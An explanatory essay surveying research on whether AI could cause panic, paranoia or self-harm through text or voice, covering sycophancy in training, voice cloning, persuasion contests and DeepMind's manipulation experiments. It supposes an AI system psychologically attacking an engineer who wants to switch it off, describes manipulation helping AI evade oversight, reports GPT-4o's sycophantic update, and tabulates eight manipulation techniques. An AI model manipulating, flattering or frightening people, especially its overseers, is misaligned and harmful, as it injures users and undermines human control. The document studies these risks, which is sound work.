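# Psychological attack by AI: how voice and text can cause panic, paranoia or self-harm

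## What a psychological attack by an AI would be

A psychological attack is communication meant to impair the target's mental state, whatever else the sender hopes to gain. Stalkers and interrogators used such attacks long before computers existed. Software can now hold a conversation for weeks, write in almost any style and imitate a particular person's voice. This raises the question of whether a system could use speech or text alone to disable a person who works against it. The person might be an engineer who wants to switch the system off, an inspector, or a volunteer who turns down its work. Someone who cannot sleep, or who has come to suspect every colleague, is out of action for as long as that lasts, so the system would not need to kill them or win them over.

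### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. A woman is persuading her brother to take the early train when she shows him on the timetable that the late one misses his connection. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. She manipulates him if she tells him that only a selfish son would keep their mother waiting. Deception is deliberately causing a false belief, as when she falsely says that the railway has cancelled the late train. Coercion is getting compliance by threats or by removing a person's options. She coerces him if she threatens to tell his employer about his drinking unless he takes the early train.

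*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), draws much the same distinctions. It treats deception as a special case of manipulation but keeps coercion separate, because coercion narrows a person's options rather than corrupting how they choose. Kiener's *Coercion* separates physical coercion, which moves or confines the body, from volitional coercion, which works through threats like the robber's "your money or your life". A system that only talks or writes can use only volitional coercion, and it has more to threaten with if it can send e-mail or publish a page than if it is confined to a chat window.

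Philosophers have not agreed on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) sorts most theories into those that see it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion, and describes problem cases for each. Guilt trips and nagging happen openly, so manipulation cannot be defined simply as hidden influence. Graphic pictures of what smoking does appeal to emotion, but few people would call them manipulative. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, raises the suspicion that no definition will ever capture the idea. For judging a chatbot, the main point is that an emotional appeal is not manipulative merely because it is emotional. If a user plans to drive home drunk, a chatbot may be right to warn them about the risk in strong words.

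A psychological attack can use any of these means, but with a different aim. A manipulator weakens someone's reasoning to change a belief or decision, whereas an attacker wants the impairment itself. An attack can therefore succeed even if the target believes none of it. For example, someone can lose sleep over a stream of accusing messages despite knowing that every accusation is false. So experiments in which a chatbot shifts people's opinions are only indirect evidence about whether a chatbot could injure someone's mind.

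### Panic, paranoia and self-harm

The harms at issue develop at very different speeds, and researchers know more about the causes of some than of others.

Of the three harms, panic happens fastest. *Panic Attack Prediction Using Wearable Devices and Machine Learning* gives the standard clinical description of a panic attack: an abrupt surge of intense fear that peaks within minutes, with at least four symptoms from a list that includes palpitations, trembling, shortness of breath and fear of dying. Someone who gets terrifying news, such as a parent on the telephone, may be frightened without having a panic attack in this sense. But it is comparatively easy to connect the reaction to the message that caused it, because they are only minutes apart.

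Paranoia is an unfounded belief that other people intend to harm you. It becomes a delusion when the person remains convinced of it despite strong evidence against it. Delusions usually take days to months to develop, and much else can happen in the person's life during that time. According to *The Psychogenic Machine (2025)*, many reported cases slide gradually from ordinary chatbot use into delusion, and many of the people already had a mental health condition. Although two of them are clinicians who have seen similar cases in British mental health clinics, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) say in *Technological folie à deux* that causality is hard to infer from such reports. Someone who is becoming manic may well sleep less and type more, so long nights with a chatbot can be partly a symptom. *Rethinking AI Psychosis (2026)* points out that, without systematic research, nobody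 knows what most of these people were suffering from. The cautious term is therefore "AI-associated psychosis", which means a loss of contact with reality that coincides with heavy chatbot use, without implying that either caused the other.

Self-harm often follows a long build-up but sometimes happens in an acute crisis. Its causes are the hardest to separate, since illness, loss, isolation and chance may all contribute, and a chat log cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot. The evidence is also mixed. Dohnány and colleagues cite press reports of suicides that followed intense chatbot use, but also research in which some users reported fewer suicidal thoughts. Because self-harm can kill, the term "non-lethal" can describe only the means of a psychological attack.

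### Accident, misuse and the system's own initiative

An AI product can harm its users without anyone intending it, for example because its makers rewarded the wrong thing in training or did not foresee how a person in distress would use it. Even if the harm is serious, this is not a psychological attack, because nobody set out to impair anyone.

A person can also use AI against someone else. Fraudsters and stalkers have their own motives, choose the victim and decide when to continue, and they use the AI to write fluent text, imitate a voice or produce large numbers of messages. The section on manipulation in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is mainly about this kind of misuse.

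The opening question, however, is about an AI system that acts against a person on its own initiative. The same report mentions this possibility among its loss-of-control scenarios, in which manipulation helps AI systems evade human oversight. A case would count if the system chose harmful communication as a way to reach some goal and no human had told it to, whether or not software has intentions in the full human sense. However, an observer who sees only the finished message cannot tell whether a person ordered it.

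### How a chatbot produces its replies

A chatbot produces its replies with a language model, a system trained on text. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete.

Developers train the model in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This rewards continuations that are plausible but not necessarily true, and Dohnány and colleagues say this is why chatbots sound fluent and confident whether or not they are right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stages for ChatGPT. The company first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model write its own responses, rates them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make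 highly rated responses more likely.

A model bases each reply on its context, which includes the user's latest message, the earlier messages in the conversation and, in some products, notes saved from previous conversations. It cannot see the user's face or call a relative to check a story. If a man has written for two weeks that his neighbours are spying on him, the next reply continues from those messages and can feed a false belief back to him.

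The context usually also holds a system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator (the company or person running the service) that the user normally does not see. The operator can use these instructions to greatly change how a model treats people without retraining it. Akbulut and colleagues gave the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, different system prompts for different groups of participants. In one prompt they told it to pursue a hidden goal with specific manipulative techniques, and in another they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive.

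An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as publishing a web page, with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which reaches only the people who open it, an agent can affect people who never chose to use it.

### Why training on approval favours flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The usual explanation starts with the people whose ratings guide the training. They like to hear that they are right, so they give agreement a little extra credit, and training turns the credit into a habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on such ratings.) In the idealised case, training changes the probability of each possible reply like this:

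new probability = old probability × e^(βr) ÷ Z

Here r is the reply's reward, β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that the user has said something false, that β is 1, and that agreeing replies earn one unit more than correcting ones. A model that agreed half the time before training will agree 73% of the time afterwards. One that agreed only 1% of the time will rise to just under 3%. Training on approval therefore shifts the rate of agreement most when the model was about equally likely to agree or correct. This is a problem with delusions, because a model may have reliable information about the boiling point of water but has none about whether a user's colleagues are plotting.

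On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version validated users' doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made things worse. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company launched the update because the users who tried it liked it. Within days, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt as a stopgap and then restored the older version.

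But approval explains only part of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. After fine-tuning on example responses, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguished two forms of sycophancy. Deference to a claim in the question was present in every model straight after pre-training. Giving way when the user objects to an answer was largely absent then, but appeared in every model that had undergone later training.

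The studies partly conflict. The pre-trained models that Yang and colleagues tested dropped correct answers under challenge 59 to 78% of the time, whereas those that Yao and colleagues tested mostly kept theirs. The difference may come from the tests, since one set of challenges escalated to arguments and citations and the other was just "Are you sure?" Both teams also used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The most likely explanation is that models pick up a good deal of sycophancy from their training text and examples, and that careless use of approval ratings can then make it much worse, as it did in GPT-4o. If so, removing the thumbs-up button would not eliminate sycophancy.

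### How synthetic speech works

Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, distinguish three techniques. Text-to-speech uses one component to convert text into speech sounds, another to predict the acoustic features of those sounds, and a third, the vocoder, to build the sound wave. Voice conversion takes a recording of one speaker and replaces the voice with another person's while keeping the words. Voice cloning starts from text, like text-to-speech, but adds a numerical summary of a particular person's voice, which the system extracts from a recording of them.

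Many recent systems generate speech much as a chatbot generates text. The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report (2026)* explains that they split sound into tokens and predict the next one, using a short clip of a person's voice as the example to imitate. They need no separate training on that voice, and for some systems a few seconds of audio are enough.

People are bad at recognising cloned voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that people mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time and recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that clones made with a commercial tool from about four minutes of recordings each could sound as real as human voices. However, the researchers had cleaned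 up all the clips, even removing the human speakers' breaths, which may have taken away useful clues. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), average accuracy on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls was below chance. Participants in such tests are calm and know that some of the voices are fake, unlike someone who answers the phone and hears their daughter crying.

### Five questions for every case

A psychological attack by an AI could involve a crying voice on the telephone, a month of late-night chat or a hostile web page. These cases have little in common, but five questions help to compare them.

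1. Who was the target, and did they choose to talk? People who develop delusions in conversation with a chatbot keep coming back to it. An opponent of an AI system has no such reason to go on listening.
2. Who intended harm? It may have been a user, a company, the system itself or nobody.
3. How long did the exposure last? An effect that takes weeks of conversation to build gives the target, and the people around them, weeks in which to notice.
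4. What harm did anyone measure? A changed opinion, an hour of terror, a diagnosis and a death are different things. As Akbulut and colleagues say, researchers cannot defend inducing real harm in an experiment, so controlled studies measure mild substitutes, and the serious harms turn up in cases that have no comparison group.
5. What stopped it, or could have? A user can close a chat, and a parent can hang up and ring the child. The subject of a published accusation can do neither.

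## AI against expert human persuaders

The best measurements of how language models can affect people through words alone come from research on persuasion. The toughest of these tests compared models with champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments (they published their plans before collecting the data) and analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

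### The contests

In the first three experiments, each participant exchanged typed messages with a partner who argued for one of ten positions on British policy. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a human or an AI. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' second ratings, adjusted for their first ratings.

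Some of the human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, and others had qualified through a four-round online persuasion tournament. Another 56 were debaters of world-championship level, who chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants for about an hour and a half, and could earn cash bonuses of £1,000. For the third experiment, the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare.

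The AI beat all of these groups, and no individual human did better than it. In the first two experiments it moved people by 13.9 points on average, so someone who would otherwise have ended on 40 would end on about 54. The debaters moved people 6.0 points less than the AI did, and the canvassers 5.9 points less.

The researchers then gave 43 of the elite debaters a coaching tool. The debaters could use it to practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The coached debaters still finished 4.1 points behind.

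In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either the model Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with a control group, participants gave an average of 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3p more after talking to the AI.

It is easy to give away a pound you have just received. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT or another person did not change the amount. The larger sum may not fully explain this, because ChatGPT was advising participants rather than asking for donations. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the 21p as evidence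 that AI can sway people's larger decisions.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to roughly zero. The researchers also offered participants in the fundraising experiment a new £1 bonus and found no remaining effect on what they gave.

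### Why the AI won

The AI wrote much more than the human debaters, and almost instantly. To test whether this explained its lead, the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
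| AI held to human pace | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

When slowed to human pace, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues think it normally wins because it can fit more factual claims into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a human or an AI no longer made a clear difference.

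Charm seems to have mattered less. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments about 12 points weaker than the unrestricted AI's, but felt only about 7 points less understood. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

Slowing the AI changed the length of its messages, the waiting time and the number of claims at once, so this test alone cannot show that the claims made the difference. *Just the Facts* (2026) separates these factors better, using conversations in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The AI became much less effective when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. It remained about as effective as before when they told it only to supply relevant facts, without trying to persuade anyone.

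However, the same experiment included an AI told to be brief, which made about a third fewer claims and was not detectably less persuasive. This result may still be compatible with the idea that the number of claims matters. In the contests, the effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each extra claim added less than the one before. On that curve, going from 37 claims to 12 lowers the effect by about 4 points, but losing a third of the claims lowers it by only about 1.5. The comparisons in *Just the Facts* had a margin of error of around 4 points, too wide to detect such a small loss. Most likely, facts are essential, and the AI's large supply of them gives it a further, smaller advantage.

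Making so many claims at once may become manipulative. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) contrasts manipulation with giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and it is doubtful that anyone can inspect 37 claims in 15 minutes. In the contests, participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. If the AI had simply overwhelmed people's judgement, its effects would probably have faded faster than the humans' did. They did not, but so little of either effect remained after several months that this is weak evidence.

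### What training, prompting and personal details add

The emphasis on facts came from an earlier and larger study in *Science*, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (December 2025). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues to find out what makes one AI more persuasive than another.

Training made a large difference to how persuasive the models were. The researchers built a second model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. For commercial models, which were more persuasive to begin with,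 the method added less than a point on average. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI trained them after pre-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers estimated that a hundred times more computing power in pre-training would add slightly less than that.

Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use, framing an issue around the listener's moral values and getting people to talk about their own experiences, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

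In the *Science* study, the AI became only slightly more persuasive when it could tailor its arguments to the person, a capability many people worry about. Giving the model people's existing views, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, that tailored messages did little better than a single generic one. They found little benefit from conversation either, whereas in the much larger *Science* study conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

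The findings on personalisation are good news about political advertising, but they are weaker evidence about an attack on one person. A voter's age and party affiliation give a persuader little useful information. An attacker who knew about someone's illness, debts or family quarrels could use them to make threats, and none of these experiments tested that.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims, since explicitly telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the best of everything they tested would move people by 15.9 points,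 and those who disagreed at the start by 26.1, with 30% of its claims inaccurate.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these people had agreed to listen to an argument. Chatbot users usually want help with something else, such as an e-mail or a recipe, so a chatbot would have to influence them in passing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this kind of influence on 3,160 people. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI argued openly.

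The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. These points are not comparable with those on the 0-to-100 scales above. Because a chatbot cannot make its users take part in a debate, Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracy.

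This is the longest and most realistic of the experiments. It is evidence against the idea that a chatbot can covertly change someone's beliefs while helping with everyday tasks. But the covert chatbot argued its case only when the subject came up, and most people do not discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day, so users may have seen very little of the argument. A system designed to influence someone could raise the subject itself. The chatbot also argued against what its users believed, whereas in a delusional spiral the chatbot agrees with the user. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a chatbot strengthens a fear that someone already has.

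### From winning arguments to damaging minds

There are several reasons to doubt that an AI that can out-argue a world-class debater could therefore drive an engineer who opposes it to panic or paranoia.

One is that the engineer does not have to take part. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that experiments guarantee the attention that persuaders elsewhere must work to get. When one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, 1.7% of those targeted replied. However, ignoring messages protects people less from threats than from arguments, because they have usually read a threat by the time they delete it.

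It is less clear that a warning helps people who stay and listen. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, but *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, stated in its title.

The experiments also measured opinions, not distress. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI moved people to act, but that the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Changes in opinion are therefore a poor guide to actions such as signing a petition, and a worse guide to whether someone will have a breakdown.

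It is also unclear whether the AI's main strength, its large supply of facts, would help much in causing terror. Facts help to win an argument about rail fares, but they are not usually what terrifies people. The participants were also calm, paid volunteers discussing matters that did not closely affect their own lives. Most of the experiments were in writing. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with an AI shift opinions too, but again only opinions changed.

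Persuasion research is most relevant to paranoia, because paranoia involves false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against conspiracy theories that 3,996 Americans were unsure about. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had misled them than after it had debunked the theory. Later corrections reversed the effect, whereas delusions tend to persist despite correction. Telling the models to be accurate made them far worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. So an AI can create a false suspicion, at least in someone who is undecided, but nobody in these experiments came to hold one with the fixed conviction of paranoid illness.

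These experiments, however, cannot show how much distress a model could cause, because nobody was trying to hurt the participants. The researchers trained and selected models for their effect on opinions, which made the models more persuasive, but they did not train or select any for causing distress. Averages could also hide a rare harm. If one participant in two thousand had become seriously disturbed, the average opinion would have stayed the same, and an attacker targeting one person does not need a method that works on most people.

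This reply is correct and means that these studies set no upper limit, but it gives no reason to think the limit is high. Hackenburg and colleagues note that influential theories of communication predict hard limits on how far people can be persuaded. However, a person who resists arguments well may still be easy to frighten. To learn more, researchers would have to study models that target people's emotions. The closest they have come in controlled experiments is to tell a model to use techniques such as appeals to fear and guilt.

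## The Google DeepMind manipulation experiments

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published nine studies in which a chatbot running on Gemini 3 Pro tried to sway people who did not know its goal. The studies included 10,101 people, counting a comparison group that did not use the chatbot: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each country had one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

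### A chatbot with a hidden goal

Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies they judged a national issue, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies they chose between two supplements, for example a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves some people groggy and a slower one that does not cause grogginess.

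About a third of them then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a Gemini that had a hidden goal, such as persuading them to favor the risky fund, and instructions to pursue it by manipulation. Another third talked to a Gemini that also had a hidden goal, but the researchers had told it not to deceive anyone and had not told it to manipulate. The rest read a set of cards instead.

The cards were also one-sided, so the studies compare a conversation with a written case for the same side. Because no group talked to an AI that was open about its goal, the results cannot show how much the secrecy mattered.

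Participants then gave their view again, and the researchers counted two kinds of change. People who had started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint. For people who had started neutral or already leaned the same way, the view counted as strengthened if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

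The researchers also tested whether people would act on their views. Policy participants could sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. Finance participants could ask to see an adviser and stake an extra £1 on their investment plan. Health participants could also ask for advice and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, the funds and the supplements, and debriefed everyone at the end.

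### The eight techniques

The team counted eight techniques, which they chose from an earlier classification after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The second column below follows their definitions, and the third gives the likely reason each technique weakens reasoning.

| Technique | What the model does | Why it weakens reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a danger or invents one | The danger takes up the person's attention, and stopping to check feels unsafe |
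| Appeal to guilt | Makes the person feel they have done wrong, or would do wrong by not acting | Giving in becomes a way to relieve the feeling |
| Doubt in one's surroundings | Questions what other people, the media or institutions tell the person | The person loses the sources they would use to check a claim |
| Doubt in one's own perception | Questions the person's memory, abilities or view of events | The person stops relying on their own judgement |
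| Othering and maligning | Attributes bad qualities to another group or blames it unfairly | Dislike of a group replaces judgement of its arguments |
| Social conformity pressure | Presses the person to follow a group's norms | Popularity stands in for evidence |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pretends that time or supply is running out | The person has no time to compare options |
| False promises | Offers a reward that is very unlikely to come | The person weighs a benefit that does not exist |

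Fear and guilt put pressure on a single decision, and the pressure can stop once the person has made it. The two kinds of doubt could do more lasting damage, because they affect how people correct their mistakes. Someone who wrongly suspects a colleague would normally ask a friend, or think back to what the colleague did. If they no longer trust the friend or their own memory, neither can correct the suspicion. These two techniques are therefore the most relevant of the eight to paranoia.

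Doubt can also be justified, since newspapers and friends are sometimes wrong, and the researchers' definition of doubt in one's surroundings does not exclude justified doubt. In a separate test, they had the model simply help simulated users reach a decision. Only 1.9% of its replies contained any of the eight techniques, but doubt in one's surroundings was relatively common among them. Some of the replies counted as raising such doubt may have been good advice about unreliable sources.

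### How often the model manipulated

In the policy studies, 30.3% of replies contained at least one manipulative technique when the model was told to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it had only the hidden goal. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common techniques in both cases. The 8.8% figure is more worrying, because an operator could easily give a chatbot a sales target or a political aim without mentioning manipulation.

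Both figures are rough. Another language model did the counting, and the researchers used it only on the policy conversations because they had not validated it on the others. It was 95% accurate on clear examples but matched human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set made up largely of borderline cases. Experts who labelled a small sample of the harder cases agreed with the model more than with the lay raters, but their agreement with the model was only slightly above chance. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably too large to be a counting error, but a difference of two or three points between two models would mean little.

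### What an odds ratio of 1.83 means

Akbulut and colleagues report the effects on people as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Among policy participants who started on the opposite side, 232 of those who talked to the AI with only a hidden goal changed sides and 276 did not, so their odds of changing were 232 ÷ 276, or 0.84. Of those who read the cards, 174 changed sides and 379 did not, so their odds were 0.46. The odds ratio is 0.84 ÷ 0.46, or 1.83.

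A ratio of 1 would mean that the AI and the cards did equally well. After talking to the AI, 46% of people changed sides, compared with 31% after reading the cards, so a ratio of 1.83 does not mean that 83% more people changed sides.

The table lists all the odds ratios relative to the cards. An asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

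| Outcome | AI's instructions | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View strengthened | Manipulate | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| View strengthened | Hidden goal only | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Changed sides | Manipulate | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| Changed sides | Hidden goal only | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Signed petition or sought advice | Manipulate | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Signed petition or sought advice | Hidden goal only | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
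| Committed money | Manipulate | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
| Committed money | Hidden goal only | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

The ratio of 4.76 in finance is so high mainly because the finance cards strengthened so few people's views. Among people who were neutral or already leaned the AI's way, the AI told to manipulate strengthened the views of 49% in finance, 56% in policy and 59% in health. The cards did so for 17%, 47% and 58%. At getting people to change sides, however, the AI did best in finance in absolute terms as well as relative to the cards.

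One result was reversed in health, where the AI with only a hidden goal strengthened the views of 50% of people, fewer than the cards did. Participants also rated this chatbot less knowledgeable than the one in the policy studies (2.8 out of 5 against 4.3) and found it repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The cards may also have been unusually convincing because they were written as reviews by people who had tried the supplements.

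All twelve outcomes (four in each of the three subjects) differed between countries. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, whereas British and American participants differed in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit money and to sign a petition or ask for advice, even though fewer of them had strengthened their views. These comparisons combine the AI groups with the card readers, and the policy issues differed between countries, so they do not show that Indians are easier for an AI to manipulate. They are still good evidence that results from one country may not hold in another.

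### More manipulation, little more success

The most important finding is that, in the policy studies, instructing the AI to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies containing a manipulative technique but did not significantly change any of the four policy outcomes. About 49% of people changed sides with the instruction, compared with 46% without it. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative techniques (propensity) does not reliably predict how often people change as a result (efficacy).

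The instruction to manipulate probably helped a little. Across the three subjects, the manipulative version did significantly better than the other version on three of the twelve outcomes. Its odds ratio was also higher on eight of the other nine outcomes and equal on the last. Nobody counted the techniques used in finance and health, so we don't know how much more the model manipulated people there.

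The modest gain makes sense if people changed mainly because of ordinary argument. More than two-thirds of the replies from the AI told to manipulate contained none of the eight techniques, and in the persuasion contests of Hackenburg and colleagues, supplying facts mattered most. The efficacy measure records a change whether the cause was a frightening exaggeration or a sound point about train fares.

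People were less likely to move towards the AI's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned a group or cast doubt on people's surroundings. The team had to revise these correlations after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The correlations do not show that the techniques caused the results. A model may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped.

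Many safety tests only count manipulative phrases in a model's replies. These counts are useful because they can reveal manipulative behavior before release, and that behavior is objectionable even when it fails to influence anyone. But a developer who halves the count cannot assume that people are half as likely to be swayed. A model that uses none of these phrases could still sway many people with one-sided arguments.

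An appeal to fear may frighten a reader without persuading them to support a policy, but the researchers did not measure fear. They did ask participants whether they had enjoyed the conversation. In the policy studies, enjoyment ratings were almost the same with the instruction to manipulate (4.09 out of 5) as without it (4.08). Any appeals to fear were evidently mild enough for people to enjoy the conversation, so the model's failure to persuade them is little evidence of what a model could do if it tried to terrify someone.

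### The experiment nobody may run

Researchers cannot ethically have a chatbot try to harm people and then count the panic attacks or injuries. Akbulut and colleagues cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of principles for research on human beings, for the rule against causing real harm. Consent would not solve the problem, because people who know that a chatbot is about to try to frighten them are not in the same position as people it takes by surprise, and people who do not know have not agreed to it. So there is no direct measurement of how well an AI can cause panic, paranoia or self-harm, and there is unlikely to be one.

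One substitute for real users is a second language model that plays the human, which lets researchers allow the tested model to behave worse than they would with real people. Akbulut and colleagues wrote four such characters, who differed in how much they knew and how readily they gave in. Manipulative techniques appeared in 64.5% of replies to them when the model was told to manipulate and in 22.3% when it was not, both more than twice the rates with real people. The researchers think that the simulated users behaved differently from real ones. Other teams use the same approach to test how models respond to delusional users. These tests can show what a model will write, but not how it would affect a frightened person, such as whether they would lose sleep.

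The evidence on mild outcomes, such as a changed opinion or a donated pound, comes from randomised trials with real people, so it is the best evidence of cause and effect, but it is only indirect evidence about serious harm. The DeepMind studies did not set out to test especially vulnerable people, and they left out mental health, companionship and romance, which the researchers name as subjects for future work.

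Records of real harm do include psychosis and death, but they lack a comparison group. They are also a skewed sample, since cases reach doctors, journalists and courts because they ended badly. Companies could produce better evidence without hurting anyone on purpose. A developer that releases a safer version of a chatbot to some users first could compare how often signs of crisis appear in that group and among the other users. This would measure real outcomes, and the comparison would be fair if the company chose the first group at random. The company would also have to publish what it found.

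### Company thresholds for manipulation

Google uses experiments of this kind to decide whether a model is safe to release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, the point at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The level remains in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which dates from April and was still the newest version Google DeepMind listed in late July. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe additional harm could reasonably follow. Google calls the level exploratory, and the framework sets no odds ratio or other numerical threshold for it.

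Before the first public release of a new frontier model, Google tests how close the model is to each level. An alert threshold is supposed to give warning before the model reaches a level, and crossing it triggers a closer assessment and a response plan. If a model reaches the level, Google may release it only after an internal body has accepted a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Google also recommends protecting such a model against theft by insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It considers costlier security unnecessary because harm from manipulation would develop slowly and society could defend itself. That may be true of a propaganda campaign, but a phone call can terrify someone in a minute.

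The framework treats manipulation as something people do with a model. It covers a model acting on its own initiative separately, under misalignment. The first misalignment threshold depends on whether the model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight. It does not cover frightening or manipulating the people overseeing the model.

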